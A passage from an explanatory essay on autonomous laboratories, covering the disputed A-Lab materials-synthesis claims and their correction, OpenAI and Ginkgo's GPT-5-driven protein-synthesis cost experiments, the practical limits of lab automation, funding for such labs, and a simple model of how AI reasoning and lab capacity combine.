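Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how the A-Lab works. The team first picked target compounds from the Materials Project, a database of calculated materials. They chose targets that should be stable in open air and whose ingredients were easy to get. The laboratory then went through these steps for each target:

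1. Software trained on 33,343 published recipes finds known materials similar to the target and borrows their ingredients. A second program suggests a temperature.
2. A robot weighs the powders, mixes them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes, and dries the mixture in a crucible.
3. A robotic arm puts the crucible into one of four furnaces, which hold eight samples each. The furnace warms up slowly, stays at full temperature for four hours and cools down.
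4. Other robots grind the product to powder and put it in an X-ray machine for an eight-minute scan.
5. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern that depends on how their atoms are arranged. Software compares the pattern with those of known compounds and of the target, and estimates how much of the sample is the target.
6. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, the software chooses a new recipe.

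Powders usually react two at a time, and a reaction can stall at an intermediate compound that has little tendency to react further. The software therefore repeats a failed recipe at a lower temperature to see which intermediates form, then looks for ingredients that avoid the unreactive ones. For one calcium iron phosphate, it found a route with almost ten times as much energy driving the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%. The software can also use its record of past reactions to rule out up to 80% of the possible recipes for a target without testing them, so the same furnaces can achieve more.

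### The claim of 41 new compounds

In November 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, running 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World (2024). Chemists objected within days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

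Much of the dispute is about how different atoms are arranged in a crystal. If a compound contains magnesium and nickel, the two metals can alternate in a fixed pattern or fill the same positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered patterns, because disorder is hard to calculate, so it can predict a "new" compound that is an ordered version of one chemists already know in its disordered form. Leeman and colleagues think this happened with two-thirds of the claimed successes.

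One of them was an oxide of magnesium, manganese and nickel, which chemists had reported in disordered form in 1995. Ordering should raise one peak in its X-ray pattern from 33% to 59% of the height of the tallest peak, but the peak the A-Lab measured was far too low for an ordered structure. Another contained lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony look almost the same in X-ray scans, so the scan couldn't show whether the two were ordered. Leeman and colleagues think the robots had made a relative of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

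They also found that in half of the samples the A-Lab had classed as full successes, the software's interpretation fitted the X-ray data very badly, often missing large peaks. Robert Palgrave of University College London, who helped lead the critique, compared the software's work to that of a complete novice.

Ceder replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the results. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In an *Author Correction* published in 2026, Szymanski and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They dropped one compound that the training data had included by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive. The paper now reports 36 successes out of 57, and "novel materials"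 in its title has been changed to "inorganic materials".

The two sides still count successes differently, because Szymanski and colleagues include disordered versions of the target. Their corrected claim is that the laboratory can work out how to make about two compounds a day without being given a recipe for them. That would be useful to anyone who needs samples, but it is a much smaller achievement than discovering 41 materials.

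The robots worked well. The weak step was interpretation, which is a kind of thinking, and it took more than two years to settle what 17 days of experiments had produced. Better software could prevent many of the errors, but where X-rays can't distinguish two metals, somebody has to measure the sample with another instrument.

One such laboratory also could not keep up with the predictions. Google DeepMind had by then announced up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. Even at the rate the A-Lab team first claimed, the lab would need about 2,500 years to make them all. Leeman and colleagues looked at a small part of that list and noticed the same problem with disorder.

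### What still needs a person

The A-Lab now runs through the night, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder bottle stops the work, and the robots can't always restart it. A graduate student then gets an alert and can log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. People also choose what to study and keep improving the machines.

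According to the 2023 paper, staff also did more mundane jobs. They loaded vials and crucibles, refilled powders and cleaned the holders for the X-ray machine. The stations had an average fault rate of 3.9% over a year and a half. If each station had a fault with 3.9% of its samples, three stations handling 21 samples each per day would have two or three faults a day in total, so somebody would need to be on call.

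Scientific American puts the A-Lab's speed at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher but doesn't explain the comparison. At the A-Lab's 21 experiments a day, a hundredfold advantage would mean that a chemist finishes one experiment about every five days. A chemist with a furnace that holds eight samples should manage more than that, so the hundredfold figure is probably too high for simple experiments. Speed may have another benefit, since Ceder says people lose interest in a question if they have to wait three months for an answer, and ask different questions when answers come quickly.

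### GPT-5 and 36,000 protein recipes

Biologists can make proteins without living cells using an extract of broken-up bacteria. They add DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and other chemicals. The ingredients affect one another, so finding a cheap mixture that works well takes many experiments.

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds robot laboratories, gave this task to the AI model GPT-5. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes six rounds of experiments on one fluorescent protein. GPT-5 designed each plate of 384 tiny wells to test 78 mixtures four times. Robots dispensed the ingredients, incubated the plates for about 20 hours and measured how brightly the wells glowed. GPT-5 then used the results to plan the next round.

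In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best mixture produced protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

Not all of the savings can be credited to GPT-5 and the robots. Halfway through, staff improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, and also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that described the previous record. Costs then fell sharply, but it is hard to tell why because these changes were made at the same time, as The Decoder points out in *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. The $698 also comes from the earlier team's own laboratory, and a better extract might have improved that team's mixture too.

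Some of the saving came from using less extract and DNA, which together had made up over 90% of the cost. The new mixtures used standard amounts of both, which GPT-5 doesn't seem to have chosen. With the old amounts, the new yield and cheaper chemicals would have cut the cost to only about $530 a gram, a saving of 24%.

GPT-5 did contribute good ideas. According to R&D World, it suggested replacing some expensive building blocks of RNA with a cheaper form before it had seen the earlier paper. The same replacement had been central to the previous record.

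That record came from far fewer experiments. *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, by Olsen and colleagues (2025), tested 1,231 mixtures and cut the cost of the chemicals, excluding extract and DNA, by an average of 95%. Smith and colleagues tested about 29 times as many and cut it by another 57%. This shows how quickly the gains from running more experiments can shrink. It doesn't show that the earlier team chose its experiments better, because the easiest savings had already been made when Smith and colleagues began. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries depend more on intelligence than on the number of experiments. His company stands to gain from that view, but these results are compatible with it.

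OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it has shown the saving for only one protein. When the team used one of the new mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six reached amounts visible in a standard laboratory test.

People also did much of the practical work. They wrote the robots' programs, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. GPT-5 made serious design errors on only two of the 480 plates. On one, a unit conversion error left every well with just two sugars, so none could make protein.

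### Many experiments at once, but no faster reactions

Robots gain most of their speed by running experiments side by side. Suppose a chemist tests ten temperatures, one a day, and then ten heating times at the best temperature. These 20 experiments take 20 days. A robot laboratory could test all 100 combinations in one day and might find a good combination that the chemist would have missed, but it would use five times as much material. Smith and colleagues write that supplies, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an autonomous laboratory. Running ten times as many experiments would therefore cost several times as much.

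Robots can also increase capacity by working at night. A week has 168 hours, so a machine that never stops can work 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. The gain is smaller in laboratories whose furnaces and incubators already run overnight.

Robots can also make experiments more repeatable, although this takes effort. In the first GPT-5 round, supposedly identical samples on some plates varied by more than 40%. Staff changed several solutions so the robots could dispense them accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. With variation of 17% instead of 40%, an equally precise average needs less than a fifth as many repeats.

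Google DeepMind points out that automation doesn't make cells grow or chemicals react any faster, and that automated laboratories suit only some fields. Slow reactions affected 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make. Staff made two of them by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to a higher temperature, which the robots had not been set up to do.

Waiting matters less when a project needs only a few rounds. The six rounds of protein experiments took six months, of which incubation needed at least five days, or 20 hours per round. Better organisation could therefore have shortened that project a lot. More robots would not shorten the breeding of five generations of mice, which takes more than a year, or a trial that has to follow patients for two years. Robots also can't quickly replace specialised strains and instruments lost in laboratory fires.

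Recursion, the drug company that dropped REC-994 after its phase 2 trial, can run up to 2.2 million cell experiments a week in Salt Lake City. That gives it many more chances to find a promising molecule, but it still has to test each candidate in patients at the same pace as other companies.

### Who is paying for the robots

Governments and companies are now building more of these laboratories. Google DeepMind reports that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network. The other figures in the table come from Google DeepMind and Scientific American.

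| Project | Cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation network | $100 million | Automated laboratories across the United States |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | $47 million | A Ginkgo robot system that opened in December 2025 |
| Nvidia and Eli Lilly | Up to $1 billion over five years | AI drug discovery |
| Materials Innovation Factory, Britain | £81 million | Materials research |
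| Innovative Genomics Institute, California | $1 million | Isolating microbes from the guts of cattle, with two staff |

These are small sums next to ordinary research budgets. The $100 million would buy about two systems like the one at Pacific Northwest, and NIH spends that much in less than a day. The Pacific Northwest system belongs to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that is awarding hundreds of millions of dollars to connect AI models with national laboratories. But the Trump administration has tried to cut many other areas of research, so some of the new capacity may replace old capacity instead of adding to it.

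Republic of Science argues that the public has to pay for large facilities because no single university would use one enough to justify the cost. It reports that China is building more than 90 very large facilities and more than tripled its spending on scientific buildings and equipment between 2015 and 2024. That is growth of at least 13% a year, which doubles spending in less than six years.

Demand from paying customers is harder to judge. Ginkgo now lets scientists anywhere submit an experiment, see a price and have its robots run it. It gets a handful of new inquiries a day, though many scientists may not know about the service because it is new. Even so, the queue is much shorter than the one for time on the Webb telescope, which is free.

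### When thinking and capacity both grow

With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the first section's output formula simplifies to

Y = 2TK / (T + K)

where T is thinking and K is laboratory capacity. Both start at 1, and so does output.

| Laboratory capacity | Output with the original amount of thinking | Output with 100× thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 1.98 |
| 2× | 1.33 | 3.92 |
| 5× | 1.67 | 9.52 |
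| 10× | 1.82 | 18.18 |

Doubling laboratory capacity raises output by only 33% if the amount of thinking stays the same, but by 98% once thinking has grown a hundredfold. More thinking therefore makes laboratories more valuable, which gives governments and companies a reason to build them.

Amodei forecasts a tenfold speed-up for biology. Raising output tenfold would require 5.3 times as much laboratory capacity, along with the hundredfold increase in thinking. If capacity grew by 13% a year, it would take more than 13 years to reach that level. Reaching it in ten years would require growth of 18% a year.

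These figures are for the case where every part of laboratory capacity grows together. Suppose instead that capacity is half robot work and half living things, such as mice and patients, and that these two also combine with an elasticity of 0.5. If robot work grows tenfold while the supply of mice and patients stays the same, capacity rises only to 1.82 times its original level. With a hundredfold increase in thinking, output is then 3.6 times the original, compared with 18 times if all capacity had grown tenfold.
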